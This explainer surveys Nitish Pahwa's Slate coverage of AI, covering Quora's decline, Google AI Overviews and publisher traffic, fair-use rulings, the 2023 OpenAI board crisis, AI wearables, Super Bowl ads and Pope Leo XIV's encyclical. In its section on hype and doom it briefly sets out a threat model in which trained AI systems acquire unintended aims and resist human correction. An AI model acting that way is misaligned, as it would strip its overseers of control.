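# Nitish Pahwa's Slate coverage of AI companies, hype and risk

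## Who Nitish Pahwa is and what the AI coverage consists of

Nitish Pahwa is a journalist who covers business and technology for Slate, an American online magazine. Much of Pahwa's work concerns generative AI and the companies that sell it. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video after training on large collections of existing work. Its most familiar products are chatbots, which answer in conversation, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok, which runs inside Elon Musk's social network X. Pahwa has written about OpenAI and X, as well as Google search, the question-and-answer site Quora, copyright, AI advertising and the politics of AI.

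Microsoft launched Slate in 1996 with the political journalist Michael Kinsley as its editor. The magazine publishes reporting and opinion, often in the same article, and its house style allows a lot of sarcasm. It also produces podcasts, including the daily news programme *What Next*. Lizzie O'Leary hosts the programme's technology edition, *What Next: TBD*, on Fridays and Sundays. The guest credits for that edition provide the firmest dates for Pahwa's career.

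In spring 2024 Pahwa came on to discuss the stock-market debut of Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, and Slate credited Pahwa as "associate writer on business and tech". MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Slate Technology* gives the same job title for a 16 August 2024 episode on Musk's use of X to promote conservative politics. By December 2025 Pahwa was a "staff writer at Slate covering business and technology", according to the episode list that accompanies Slate's *Will A.I. Take My Job?*. The beat was the same, but the new title was probably a promotion, since American magazines usually rank a staff writer above an associate writer. Neither of the 2024 episodes was mainly about AI, but both dealt with the money and politics behind a social network, and Pahwa returns to those subjects in the AI pieces.

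Nitish Pahwa is easy to confuse in a search with Nikhil Pahwa, another journalist who writes about AI. Nikhil Pahwa founded and edits the Indian publication MediaNama. He ran India's SaveTheInternet.in campaign for net neutrality and co-founded the Internet Freedom Foundation.

### The AI pieces

Three of Nitish Pahwa's recent contributions on AI can be dated from the events around them:

- December 2025: a What Next: TBD episode, "2025: Dystopian Tech of the Year", with Pahwa as guest, about a new product that took AI out of apps and websites and into physical space.
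- February 2026: an article on the AI commercials at that month's Super Bowl, with excerpts in Briefly's *The Biggest Star of the Super Bowl Isn't an Athlete-or Bad Bunny*.
- Late May 2026 or soon after: an article on *Magnifica Humanitas*, the first encyclical (a formal papal letter) of Pope Leo XIV, which the Vatican released on 25 May.

Two of these are about consumer goods and how companies push them. In its notes to the December episode, Slate complains that AI "boosters" spent 2025 forcing the technology into people's lives, whether they wanted it or not. The Super Bowl article highlights Meta's AI-equipped Oakley glasses, which the film director Spike Lee and the former football player Marshawn Lynch were to advertise. The encyclical is instead about power and human dignity. According to Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026), the Pope warned in it that the AI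 race could become a new Tower of Babel, an achievement that concentrates power, weakens truth and reduces people to data points.

Pahwa's articles on search, Quora and copyright are about what generative AI does to the people and websites whose work it draws on. Those on OpenAI and Grok are about particular companies and the people who run them. Pahwa mostly covers AI as a business reporter, usually writing about a firm, a product or a deal, so general claims about where AI is heading have to be gathered from articles written for other purposes.

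### What counts as Pahwa's view

That makes it important to know which words are Pahwa's. The body of an article is the best evidence, because Pahwa wrote it, an editor reviewed it, and readers can see the basis for each claim. But quoting a critic of OpenAI doesn't mean endorsing the criticism, and a joke about a chief executive is weak evidence of a considered position on the technology.

Headlines are much weaker evidence. At most publications editors write them, or at least have the last word, and they write them to attract readers. A website may also run one headline on the article and another in search results. The headline of Pahwa's Super Bowl piece, "The Biggest Star of the Super Bowl Isn't an Athlete—or Bad Bunny", doesn't indicate that the subject is AI. Pahwa brings up AI only in the text, remarking that even "those of us who follow this stuff for a living" could barely remember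 the AI commercials of the year before. Someone who worked from the headline would have filed the article under sport or pop music. A more pointed headline may state a stronger thesis than the article supports.

Podcast guests speak for themselves, but they speak quickly, in answer to someone else's questions, and without the chance to check a figure or add a qualification. A firm statement that Pahwa repeats in print therefore deserves more weight than one he makes only in conversation. The written notes to an episode are promotional copy from the programme. According to the notes for the August 2024 episode, Musk never wanted to keep Twitter as a town square and wanted a soapbox instead. Pahwa was the guest and may well agree, but the sentence is Slate's. The same goes for the remark about "boosters" in December 2025.

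Social media posts are the hardest to use. They can be revealing because they are the writer's own words and sometimes blunter than an editor would allow. But they are also short, often ironic, and usually part of an exchange that later readers do not see. A post can help confirm a view set out in an article, but it is a poor basis for attributing a view to the writer.

### Hype, doom and three complaints about AI

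Hype means claims about what AI does or will soon do that go beyond the evidence. These claims usually come from those who sell AI. Whether a claim is hype depends on when it was made. AI has improved so fast that a claim that was hype in 2023 may be accurate in 2026, so a sceptical article has to be judged against the products its author could have tried at the time. Its predictions, however, can be checked against what happened later.

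The other word is doomer, an informal and often dismissive name for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause an existential catastrophe. Existential risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals for a month would be a disaster, but not an existential one, because people would recover from it. In one common version of the worry, companies build systems more capable than people, training gives those systems aims that nobody intended, and the systems resist correction well enough that humans never regain control. In another, people deliberately use AI to make something like an engineered pandemic.

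People who get called "doomers" can hold quite different views. One may put the chance of such an outcome at 5 percent and find that alarming, while another thinks it nearly certain. The Contrarian's *The Pope Is Not Impressed by Your Bots*, an admiring article on the encyclical, uses the term with contempt. It praises Leo for avoiding both "apocalyptic doomerism" and "utopian technobabble", as though the two were equally bad. Its author is critical of the AI industry, so contempt for doomers isn't limited to the industry's supporters.

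Criticism of AI includes three distinct complaints: that it is oversold, that it does harm now, and that it could end in catastrophe. Guests on Slate's podcast have argued the first two.

An episode with Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter *Where's Your Ed At*, discussed the charge of overselling. It first aired in September 2025, and Slate introduced it with the line that AI can do everything "except feasibly turn a profit", although investment in AI had become a pillar of the US economy. The charge includes two claims. One is that the product does not work as well as the seller says, which tests of the product can settle. The other is that the business will not earn what investors expect, which depends on costs and revenue. An article that establishes one claim has not established the other, because a company can lose money on a program that works very well, or make money on one that works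 badly if customers are slow to notice.

Some of Slate's AI coverage concerns harms that are already happening and can be reported without forecasts. At the start of 2026, users of X were asking Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, including children, and Slate devoted an episode to it with Jason Koebler, a founder of the technology site 404 Media. In that case, the software caused harm by doing what users asked. In other cases, the harm comes from poor quality. A March 2024 episode covered scam obituaries, produced with the help of AI, that were pushing genuine ones down in Google's results. People can therefore object to AI's harms whether they think the technology is powerful or useless. The remedies also differ, since Grok's images call for limits on what a chatbot will produce, while the fake obituaries call for better ranking of search results.

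The argument about catastrophe concerns systems more capable than those that made the fake obituaries, so a disappointing chatbot does not show that later systems will be safe. A critic who concludes from overselling that there is no existential risk would also need to argue that AI will stay limited or that people will keep control of it. AI companies' warnings of extinction might themselves be exaggerations that advertise how powerful their products are. This suspicion has some basis, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But academics with no AI product to sell also signed the statement, which came from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and a seller's motive for making a claim does not determine whether the claim is true.

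People hold these positions in most combinations. AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, treats AI as transformative but rejects the idea of it as superintelligence, so a reader can agree that AI will change a great deal without accepting the usual story of how it might escape control. Someone else may fear extinction and still find this year's AI gadgets ridiculous. Pahwa's mockery of a Super Bowl commercial is good evidence of Pahwa's opinion of the commercial, and perhaps of the company that paid for it, but it doesn't show whether Pahwa fears extinction.

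## Google search, Quora and copyright

Pahwa's February 2024 article on Quora is about the volunteers who wrote for the site. The summer 2025 article on copyright is about authors who sued over the use of their books. Google is relevant to both subjects because it decides how many readers most websites get and now uses their text to write its own answers.

### Quora and its machine answers

Quora opened to the public in 2010. Its appeal was that people answered strangers' questions about subjects they knew well, for free. In an article that circulated as *How Quora Died*, Pahwa wrote that the site now held "a never-ending avalanche of meaningless, repetitive sludge". This included AI-generated entries, hateful posts, and all-caps gossip about the royal family punctuated as questions.

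Tsai (2024), in *Why Quora Isn’t Useful Anymore*, credits the article to Pahwa and quotes long passages from it. In these passages, much of the blame for Quora's decline falls on decisions the company made before ChatGPT existed. An anonymous "former Quoran" told Pahwa that the site started shortening questions, supposedly to make them more visible on Google. But specialists had come to Quora for long, specific questions, such as how much of a start-up a technical co-founder should own. Quora introduced advertising in 2016. Williams, one of the site's "Top Writers", told Pahwa that she and others asked for a share of the revenue. Quora instead gave them a partner programme that encouraged people to think up questions that would draw views but did nothing to improve the answers.

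Moderation also suffered as Quora, competing with Facebook and Google for advertisers, cut the teams that dealt with spam and trolls. According to Slashdot's *Is AI Hastening the Demise of Quora?*, Pahwa found that automating their work "did not improve the situation".

Quora was already in that condition when generative AI arrived. The site began to post AI-written answers on some question pages and to offer AI images that, in Pahwa's view, made little sense. It also made clear that users' answers could be used to train AI, so volunteers might be helping to train software that would answer questions in their place.

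The damage could also spread beyond Quora. Tsai reproduces a complaint from the game developer Tyler Glaiel, who had searched Google for whether you can melt an egg. Quora had reached the top of Google's results and was showing ChatGPT's answers there, so Google was passing them on.

The word "hastening" in Slashdot's title is about right. Former contributors can explain why they stopped writing, but their accounts can't show how much of the decline was due to AI and how much to years of spam and thin moderation. There is better evidence for a similar site, Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen compared it with programming communities on Reddit between October 2021 and March 2023. After ChatGPT came out, visits and new questions at Stack Overflow fell significantly, particularly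 on topics that ChatGPT handles well, but the Reddit communities showed no such decline. One plausible reason is that people go to Reddit partly for the company, which is harder for a chatbot to replace than a correct answer. If that's right, Quora made itself more vulnerable when it drove off the experts who had made it a community.

### How AI Overviews cost a website money

Quora shortened its questions to suit Google's search because Google sent it readers. Much of the open web, meaning independent websites that anyone can read and link to, depends on the same arrangement. Google changed that arrangement in May 2024 by launching AI Overviews in the United States, which places AI-written answers above its ordinary search results.

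A gardening site might publish an article on why tomato leaves turn yellow. Google's software draws on that article and others like it to write a paragraph listing the likely causes. The article costs as much to write as it did before, but a gardener who searches for the problem can read Google's paragraph without opening the site's page or seeing its advertisements. Alta Journal explains that online media had made money from such advertisements for more than two decades. ProMarket adds some slower losses, since a reader who never visits the site can't subscribe and may not even learn its name.

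Google disputes that this is the usual result. Liz Reid, its head of search, wrote at the launch that links in AI Overviews "get more clicks" than the same pages would as traditional listings. That may be true, but it covers only the pages that Google links from the summary and leaves out those that lose their place near the top. Roose pointed out that Google was not promising that publishers' overall search traffic would hold up.

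Google also declined to release the data behind the claim, according to Metro Silicon Valley's *Pizza Glue and Rock Eaters*. In June 2024 the British trade journal Press Gazette ran its own test of 3,300 search terms that mattered to leading publishers. AI summaries appeared at the top of the results for nearly a quarter of them, and many of the summaries had no links. The summaries pushed the first ordinary result down by a full screen. Press Gazette estimated that the publisher of that result could lose 85 percent of its clicks from the search, but it based this figure on page layout and did not count actual clicks.

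*Google's AI Overviews are cutting off the oxygen to the web* (Nolan, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center study that used the browsing records of 900 US adults for March 2025. These people clicked an ordinary result on 8 percent of visits when the results page had an AI summary, and on 15 percent when it had none. They clicked a link inside the summary on about 1 percent of visits. At these rates, websites would get about 150 visits from 1,000 results pages without summaries and about 90 from 1,000 with them, a fall of 40 percent. Even if a link gets more clicks in a summary than it would lower on the page, there are too few of those clicks to make up for the lost clicks on ordinary results.

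But Google, not Pew, chose which searches got a summary, and it tends to show one when someone types a full question. Some of those people might have found what they wanted on the results page anyway, so the gap between 8 and 15 percent may overstate the effect. Google called the method flawed and the searches unrepresentative. In August 2025 Reid replied more broadly that the total number of clicks Google sends to websites was roughly stable from year to year and that their quality had improved. Google has not released the figures that would make this a good answer to the publishers.

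Outside estimates go the other way:

| Who measured or reported it | What fell | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| Similarweb, a traffic-data company | Search traffic worldwide, in the year to July 2025 | 15 percent |
| Similarweb | Google referrals to CNN, May 2024 to May 2025 | 27.9 percent |
| Similarweb | Google referrals to Fox News, same period | 23.9 percent |
| Similarweb | All traffic to Business Insider and HuffPost, in the year to July 2025 | About 40 percent |
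| DMG Media, owner of the Daily Mail | Click-through rates in 2025 | As much as 89 percent |

The worldwide figure comes from CJR's *Traffic Apocalypse* (2025), the referral figures come from The Dispatch, and the figures for Business Insider and HuffPost come from Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025). According to Abu-Fadel's *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (2026), DMG Media gave its figure to Britain's competition regulator. The words "as much as" mark that figure as a worst case, which DMG had every reason to present first.

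None of these numbers separates the effect of AI from other causes. News traffic rises and falls with elections and wars. The Dispatch also notes a rival explanation, that the decline began in 2022, when Google started to favour pages by people with first-hand experience of their subject. On that account, a news site that mostly rewrote other outlets' stories would have lost readers even without AI answers.

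An experiment can address that problem better than a traffic chart. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) ran a field experiment to test how AI Overviews change people's behaviour, using a custom browser extension to measure clicks to outside websites and users' satisfaction. Mobile Dev Memo's *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, an interview with the two researchers, describes a significant fall in traffic for certain queries. According to the interview, the results also challenge the idea that AI answers remove only low-quality visits, which is close to the defence Reid had offered. The April 2026 draft is preliminary, and the limit to certain queries matters because someone looking for their bank's login page will click the link regardless of what Google writes above it. Still, the experiment and Pew's browsing records both suggest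 that AI Overviews reduce clicks to outside websites, and I think the burden of proof is now on Google.

In May 2026, Google went further, rebuilding its search box to take long questions, pictures and files and merging AI more closely with ordinary web search, according to Michigan Public (2026). Digiday's *Publishers brace themselves for the zero-click era amid Google’s AI search overhaul* quotes one publisher's head of audience: "We no longer consider Google as a primary referrer."

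Google has also begun to pay some publishers. The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* describes a pilot that pays them according to how much their content contributes to AI answers and other products. A hundred publishers is a tiny part of the web, and the gardening site is probably not among them. But payments tied to use would replace some of the income publishers lost when readers stopped clicking through to their sites.

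### Fair use and the books that trained the chatbots

AI Overviews take material from websites when someone searches, while Pahwa's copyright article is about an earlier stage, training, which starts with copying. A developer collects an enormous amount of text, and the software adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. Authors say that developers needed permission to copy their books. Developers respond that the copying is fair use, which US copyright law allows without the owner's permission. Judges weigh four factors, which Lee (2025) set out in testimony to the US Senate: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the original's market.

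The companies' best argument is that training is "transformative", meaning that it uses a work for a new purpose and doesn't just substitute for it. Courts tend to favor such uses. A model trained on a thousand detective novels learns how plots and sentences work, which copyright has never covered, and its users don't normally receive the novels. In June 2025 two federal judges in northern California accepted this argument within two days of each other. William Alsup, in a case that authors had brought against Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, called the training transformative, "spectacularly so". Vince Chhabria, ruling for Meta against another group of authors, found it "highly transformative". Farella Braun + Martel's *Growing Momentum for AI’s Fair Use Defense* quotes both phrases.

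EFF, a digital rights group, also warns that the lawsuits threaten useful work such as legal research and science, and could leave a few companies in control of AI. If every developer had to license every book, only the richest companies could afford to train a model.

Pahwa saw the rulings as bad news. The Week's *Intellectual property*, a digest of press comment, summarises his view in Slate that AI companies are winning the copyright battle and that everyone may suffer for it. In the digest's paraphrase, the judges had "mostly" absolved Meta and Anthropic and might have set a disastrous precedent while AI was, in Pahwa's own words, "already upending long-embattled creative sectors". The word "disastrous" may be the digest's.

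Part of Alsup's ruling went against Anthropic. Salvaggio (2025), in *In Copyright ‘Wins’ for Anthropic and Meta, Judges Leave Ample Room*, stresses that the part in the company's favour concerned books it had bought. Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. Alsup held that keeping those copies permanently was not fair use, so the company faced a trial over damages.

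The two judges also disagreed about the market. According to the law firm Fenwick, Alsup rejected the idea that competition from AI-written books counts as harm if those books don't copy anyone's work. He compared it to complaining that teaching children to write could lead to competing books. Chhabria thought this was a poor comparison because a child can't quickly produce countless competing works. He ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had not produced evidence of such harm, but he came close to telling future plaintiffs to bring some. Chhabria's argument seems stronger to me, because the fourth fair-use factor is the effect on the market, and a flood of cheap substitutes affects the market even if none of them is a copy.

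Chhabria also rejected the warning that losing in court would stop AI development. Publishers Weekly quotes him calling it "ridiculous", since companies that expect to make billions or trillions of dollars from these products would find a way to pay.

In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, which covered roughly half a million books, or about $3,000 a book. It settled because a trial risked much higher damages. US law sets damages of at least $750 for each infringed work in most cases and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, so half a million books could have cost anything from $375 million to $75 billion. Judge Alsup said he might have to hold his nose to approve the deal, according to Fortune (2025).

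The settlement was the largest payment to writers that the AI lawsuits had produced by then, and it suggests that "winning" is too simple a description. But it does not resolve Pahwa's main worry. Under Alsup's reasoning, a company can buy one copy of a novel, scan it and use it to train a commercial chatbot, and the author would earn only the royalty on that one sale.

Pahwa's fear about precedent has held up less well so far. A district judge's ruling doesn't bind other judges, even in the same courthouse, as Alsup and Chhabria showed within the week. In February 2025, another federal judge had rejected a fair use defence from Ross Intelligence, which used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing research tool. Crowell & Moring (2025), a law firm, concluded from the three decisions that AI companies have plausible defences whose success would depend on the circumstances. The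 Copyright Alliance's *Mid-Year Review* (2025), written from the rights holders' side, notes that the authors suing Meta could still pursue their claim that it had shared pirated books while downloading them.

Some record companies have since made deals with AI music generators. Universal Music settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner Music settled with Udio and Suno the following month. Each settlement included a licence for future use, which is roughly what Chhabria predicted. Such deals are easier for a record company with a huge catalogue and a legal department than for a single author or a former Quora contributor.

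None of this settles the legal position of the websites that feed AI Overviews. The June rulings were about training, as Adi Robertson of The Verge pointed out in comments that The Week also quotes, and did not address what a model's output may resemble. An AI Overview is output, written from other people's websites and shown to the readers those websites were trying to attract. In May 2024 Nilay Patel, The Verge's editor and a former copyright lawyer, argued to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that showing extracts in search results had been fair because the websites got links and visitors in return, but that without the visitors it was a "taking". Pichai replied that there was a case for fair use where the result was beneficial and transformative. By October 2026 the publishers' lawsuits over AI Overviews had stalled, according to Abu-Fadel. If a court does consider fair use, the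 click counts from Pew and from Agarwal and Sen are the sort of evidence of market harm that Chhabria said the writers suing Meta had failed to present.

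## OpenAI and the selling of AI products

Quora's chief executive, Adam D'Angelo, was on OpenAI's board when it fired Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Pahwa covered the firing in a Slate article headlined "Everything We Know About OpenAI's Shocking Ouster of Sam Altman". People outside the company knew little at that point. When the board announced the firing on 17 November, it accused Altman of being "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Board Forces Out Sam Altman, for Cause* (2023) called the statement "absolutely scathing" by the standards of corporate boards.

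### Why the board fired Altman

OpenAI was controlled by a non-profit board whose duty was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work better than people, would benefit humanity. The board could therefore dismiss Altman, the chief executive, even though investors liked him. Read writes in *The interested normie's guide to OpenAI drama* that, to people in the industry, the dismissal was on the order of Brutus assassinating Caesar. But the board couldn't make the staff accept it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and by late Tuesday Altman had his job back.

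A popular explanation that weekend was that cautious scientists had tried to stop a chief executive who was moving too fast. Pahwa's headline presents the article as a round-up of facts and doesn't name a cause, so it doesn't show whether Pahwa agreed or how much weight the writer gave to safety.

Emmett Shear, who served as the board's interim chief executive for about two days, said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The review attributed the removal to a breakdown of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development as the cause.

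Helen Toner, one of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman, gave a fuller account in a podcast interview that May. She said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter and that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. She also said Altman had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

Karen Hao's later reporting for the book *Empire of AI* supports part of this. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes the Atlantic version, which draws on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. Shortly before the firing, Altman was "seemingly trying to circumvent safety processes for expediency". Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, told three fellow board members that Altman was not the person "who should have the finger on the button for AGI". The board had already found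 that Altman had been less than forthcoming on a range of issues, including a breach of the rules of the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed new models before release.

These accounts can be reconciled. Suppose a chief executive tells the directors that a safety panel has approved a new model, and they later learn that the panel never did. Even if they don't object to that model, they can no longer rely on what the executive tells them about the next one, which might be more dangerous. So Shear and WilmerHale could be right that no particular product caused the firing, and Toner could be right that safety was a large part of why candour mattered so much. The first weekend's story of a clash between caution and speed was too simple, but it had some basis.

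Doubts about Altman's candour outlasted the crisis. In April 2026 The New Yorker published a long investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?". They discussed it with the legal scholar Kate Klonick on a Lawfare podcast episode, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). According to the episode notes, the article also covers how Altman sells OpenAI's products to investors, the public, regulators and world leaders. The blogger thezvi summed up the article's answer to its headline as "No trust" in *OpenAI #16*.

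The firing is therefore somewhat relevant to OpenAI's advertising. Directors can demand documents and question employees, yet OpenAI's directors still concluded that they weren't getting candid answers. Someone deciding whether to pay for ChatGPT has far less information. That is a reason to want independent tests of the company's product claims, though it doesn't show that any particular claim is false.

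### AI that people wear

Slate's notes for Pahwa's December 2025 podcast episode on the dystopian technology of the year describe the new device as forcing people to face AI "eye-to-eye", but don't name it or give Pahwa's reasons for choosing it. The description could fit smart glasses or a household robot.

Wearable AI had a poor record by then. Humane, a start-up founded by former Apple employees, began selling its AI Pin in April 2024 for $699. The small device clipped to clothes and answered questions aloud. Reviewers found it slow and often wrong, so the complaint that AI doesn't work was correct in this case. Within a year Humane had sold most of its assets to HP and switched off the service, leaving buyers with a pin that did almost nothing.

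A second start-up, Friend, released a pendant in 2025 that was supposed to keep its wearer company. It spent more than $1 million on New York subway ads, and Scientific American reports that people defaced them with messages such as "surveillance tool" and "get real friends". People could object without trying the pendant, because they objected to a microphone worn around others and to the idea of selling a substitute for friendship, and a pendant that worked perfectly would have made both problems worse.

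Meta's glasses are harder to dismiss as a product. According to Scientific American, people have bought more than two million pairs of the Ray-Ban version. Apple had shipped three billion iPhones by mid-2025, about 1,500 for every pair of glasses, but the iPhone went on sale about 16 years before the glasses did. Revenue from the glasses tripled in 2025, according to Slate's *Meta Glasses Are Making Us Nervous*. That episode, which has a different guest, is mostly about privacy, because anyone wearing a pair could be filming and the person opposite would not know what happened to the footage.

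The word "dystopian" fits poorly with the charge of hype. Glasses that couldn't record properly would worry nobody in the same room, so people who call the product sinister are granting that it does at least some of what Meta says. Sales figures don't answer their objection, since the person who objects is often not the person who bought the glasses. Slate complains in the episode notes that AI was pushed into people's lives "whether we wanted it or not", which is about consent more than performance.

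### The AI Super Bowl

Two months later, Meta advertised its Oakley glasses at the Super Bowl, and Pahwa wrote more about the marketing than about the glasses. In Slate's *The Biggest Star of the Super Bowl Isn't an Athlete*, Pahwa calls Spike Lee and Marshawn Lynch, the stars of the commercials, "former crypto shills" and mocks "Athletic Intelligence", Mark Zuckerberg's new name for what the glasses offer. The name doesn't change what the glasses do, which in the commercials was to film video and answer questions, according to Fortune (2026).

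Spike Lee starred in a 2021 commercial for Coin Cloud, which ran machines that sold cryptocurrency and filed for bankruptcy in February 2023. Crypto companies also advertised heavily during the 2022 Super Bowl. FTX, a crypto exchange, hired the comedian Larry David to play a man who foolishly refuses to sign up. It collapsed that November, owing customers billions of dollars.

Slashdot's *Do Super Bowl Ads For AI Signal a Bubble About to Burst?* quotes the passage in which Pahwa draws the parallel. He writes that the number of AI commercials and their "mismatch with consumer priorities" gave the 2026 game "sector-specific recession-indicator vibes". In other words, an industry that buys so much of America's most expensive advertising to sell things people aren't asking for may be close to a downturn.

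Pahwa was right about the volume of AI advertising. Nearly a quarter of the commercials were about AI, according to iSpot measurements cited in Tech Brew's *The AI bowl was a rerun of 2022* (2026). Tech Brew made the same comparison with crypto the morning after, and described the public as confused and wearied by "vague promises of world-changing AI".

The evidence that consumers didn't want the products is weaker. Slashdot's summary includes a survey finding that people feel "mostly negative" about AI-generated ads, but a viewer can dislike a commercial with synthetic actors and still use ChatGPT every day. Slashdot also includes a more relevant finding from The Washington Post, that Americans doubted the technology was good for them or for the world. But people often use things they think are bad for them, such as social networks.

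The comparison has not done well as a forecast so far. FTX failed nine months after its commercial, but nine months after the 2026 game there had been no comparable crash among the AI companies that advertised, although a bubble can last longer than that. The comparison is also selective, because people remember the Super Bowls that came before a crash and forget the car and beer companies that advertise every year without collapsing.

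The dot-com commercials at the January 2000 Super Bowl are a better parallel than crypto. Pets.com, which sold pet food online, advertised there and announced its closure that November. E-Trade, an online stockbroker, also advertised and survived. Investors lost fortunes, but buying pet food online turned out to be a good idea. If AI follows that pattern, Pahwa could be right about the finances and the technology would still change how people live.

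Some of the criticism at the 2026 game came from Anthropic, an AI company. In its commercial, a man exercising asks a person playing a chatbot how to get a six-pack and receives an advertisement instead. The commercial didn't name OpenAI, which had said it would put advertisements in the free and cheaper versions of ChatGPT. Altman said he had laughed, then called the commercial dishonest and made fun of Anthropic's smaller customer base, according to Fortune. In Amazon's commercial, Chris Hemsworth imagines ways the new Alexa+ might hurt him. Neither commercial did much to help viewers judge whether the chatbot on sale was any good.

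### What the evidence from late 2026 supports

The industry's best reply to these criticisms is that its products have improved very quickly and that people use them. Software can be remarkable even if the commercial for it is silly.

There is now a very strong reply to doubts about AI's capability. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Marketing cannot make a false proof pass that kind of check. Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that the proof and a report on AI speeding up AI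 research spooked many people in the industry.

Security research has also produced results that outsiders can check. In April 2026, thezvi described an effort by Anthropic and leading cybersecurity companies to fix thousands of previously unknown flaws found by Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. Some people called a wave of disclosures about core internet infrastructure that autumn "Black October". In *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball (2026) credits frontier AI systems with finding those flaws. Ball works for OpenAI and has an obvious interest in saying so, but the engineers who repair a flaw can check whether it exists.

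Other figures from the companies are harder to interpret. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026). An agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. The figure suggests that OpenAI relies heavily on its own products. But it measures only how much work agents do, so work that someone has to throw away would count the same as useful work.

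AI use has also grown, though more slowly than one would expect from the commercials. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53 percent of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily. Fortune reported in December 2026 that a quarter of US businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures, including more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms.

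The best evidence for the charge of hype comes from customers. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, found that 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit. "Any effect" is a low bar, and the share had not risen since the previous survey, even though the models had improved enormously. The figure depends on what the managers who responded noticed and chose to attribute to AI. Still, more of them should have noticed an effect if AI were transforming business as quickly as its sellers say.

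AI can be useful to a company without raising its profit, so it did not necessarily fail at the other 63 percent. A law firm might use a chatbot to draft a contract in one hour instead of three. If the firm bills by the hour, it loses two hours of income. If it charges a fixed fee, rivals with the same chatbot may cut their prices until the client gets the whole saving. At a third firm, the lawyers might simply go home earlier. None of these firms would report a higher profit, but in each case the client or the lawyers would be better off.

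Claude may also have succeeded because Lean can check whether a proof is valid, so it could try many approaches and keep the one that passed. Most office work has no such check. Someone has to read the contract to find the clause that the chatbot got wrong, and that can use up much of the time saved. Performance on problems with checkable answers may therefore be a poor guide to what the same model is worth to an insurance company or a hospital.

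Pahwa's scepticism about the sales pitch is well founded. A company that promises every viewer of a football game a new way to work and live is making a claim about ordinary customers, and the survey figures don't support it yet. It was fair to say in 2024 that the AI Pin didn't work, but a proof that mathematicians had been looking for since 1859 is strong evidence against saying the same of the leading models in late 2026.

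## Existential risk, Grok and the role of government

Doomers fear AI because they expect it to become extremely capable, so a machine-made proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds to their worries. It is unclear whether Pahwa shares any of those worries. Pahwa has no known public estimate of how likely AI is to cause human extinction, and no known position on the 2023 open letters about that risk or on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Alex Kantrowitz, not Pahwa, wrote the Slate article that called claims about extinction "awfully convenient".

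Pahwa came closest to writing about existential risk in two 2026 articles. One praised Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, and the other, from June, was about Elon Musk's fortune and his conduct online. Both raise the question of who has power over AI, though neither is about extinction. Whoever has that power would decide whether to build a dangerous system.

### The Pope's encyclical

Leo chose his name partly in honour of Leo XIII, whose 1891 encyclical *Rerum Novarum* confronted industrial capitalism and gave moral backing to the labour movement. *Magnifica Humanitas* takes a similar approach to AI. The Associated Press' *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* (2026) reports that Leo wants strong regulation and wants developers to work for the common good instead of profit, in everything from employment to war.

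Pahwa had already reported on some of the Pope's concerns. The Pope's warning about people becoming data points fits Quora's use of its volunteers' answers, and his warning about concentrated power is close to Pahwa's fear that AI companies were beating authors in court. This overlap may help explain Pahwa's praise for the encyclical, but praising a long document doesn't mean Pahwa accepts every argument in it or has a particular opinion about extinction.

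The sharpest criticism of the encyclical comes from people who think AI may soon surpass human abilities. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* complains that it "failed to grapple with the biggest questions", such as what role people would have alongside superintelligent machines. The article argues that many people wanted guidance on this because their governments weren't providing it. Levin's *Pope Leo's First AI Encyclical* is much warmer but makes a milder version of the same complaint, that Leo concentrates on today's technology.

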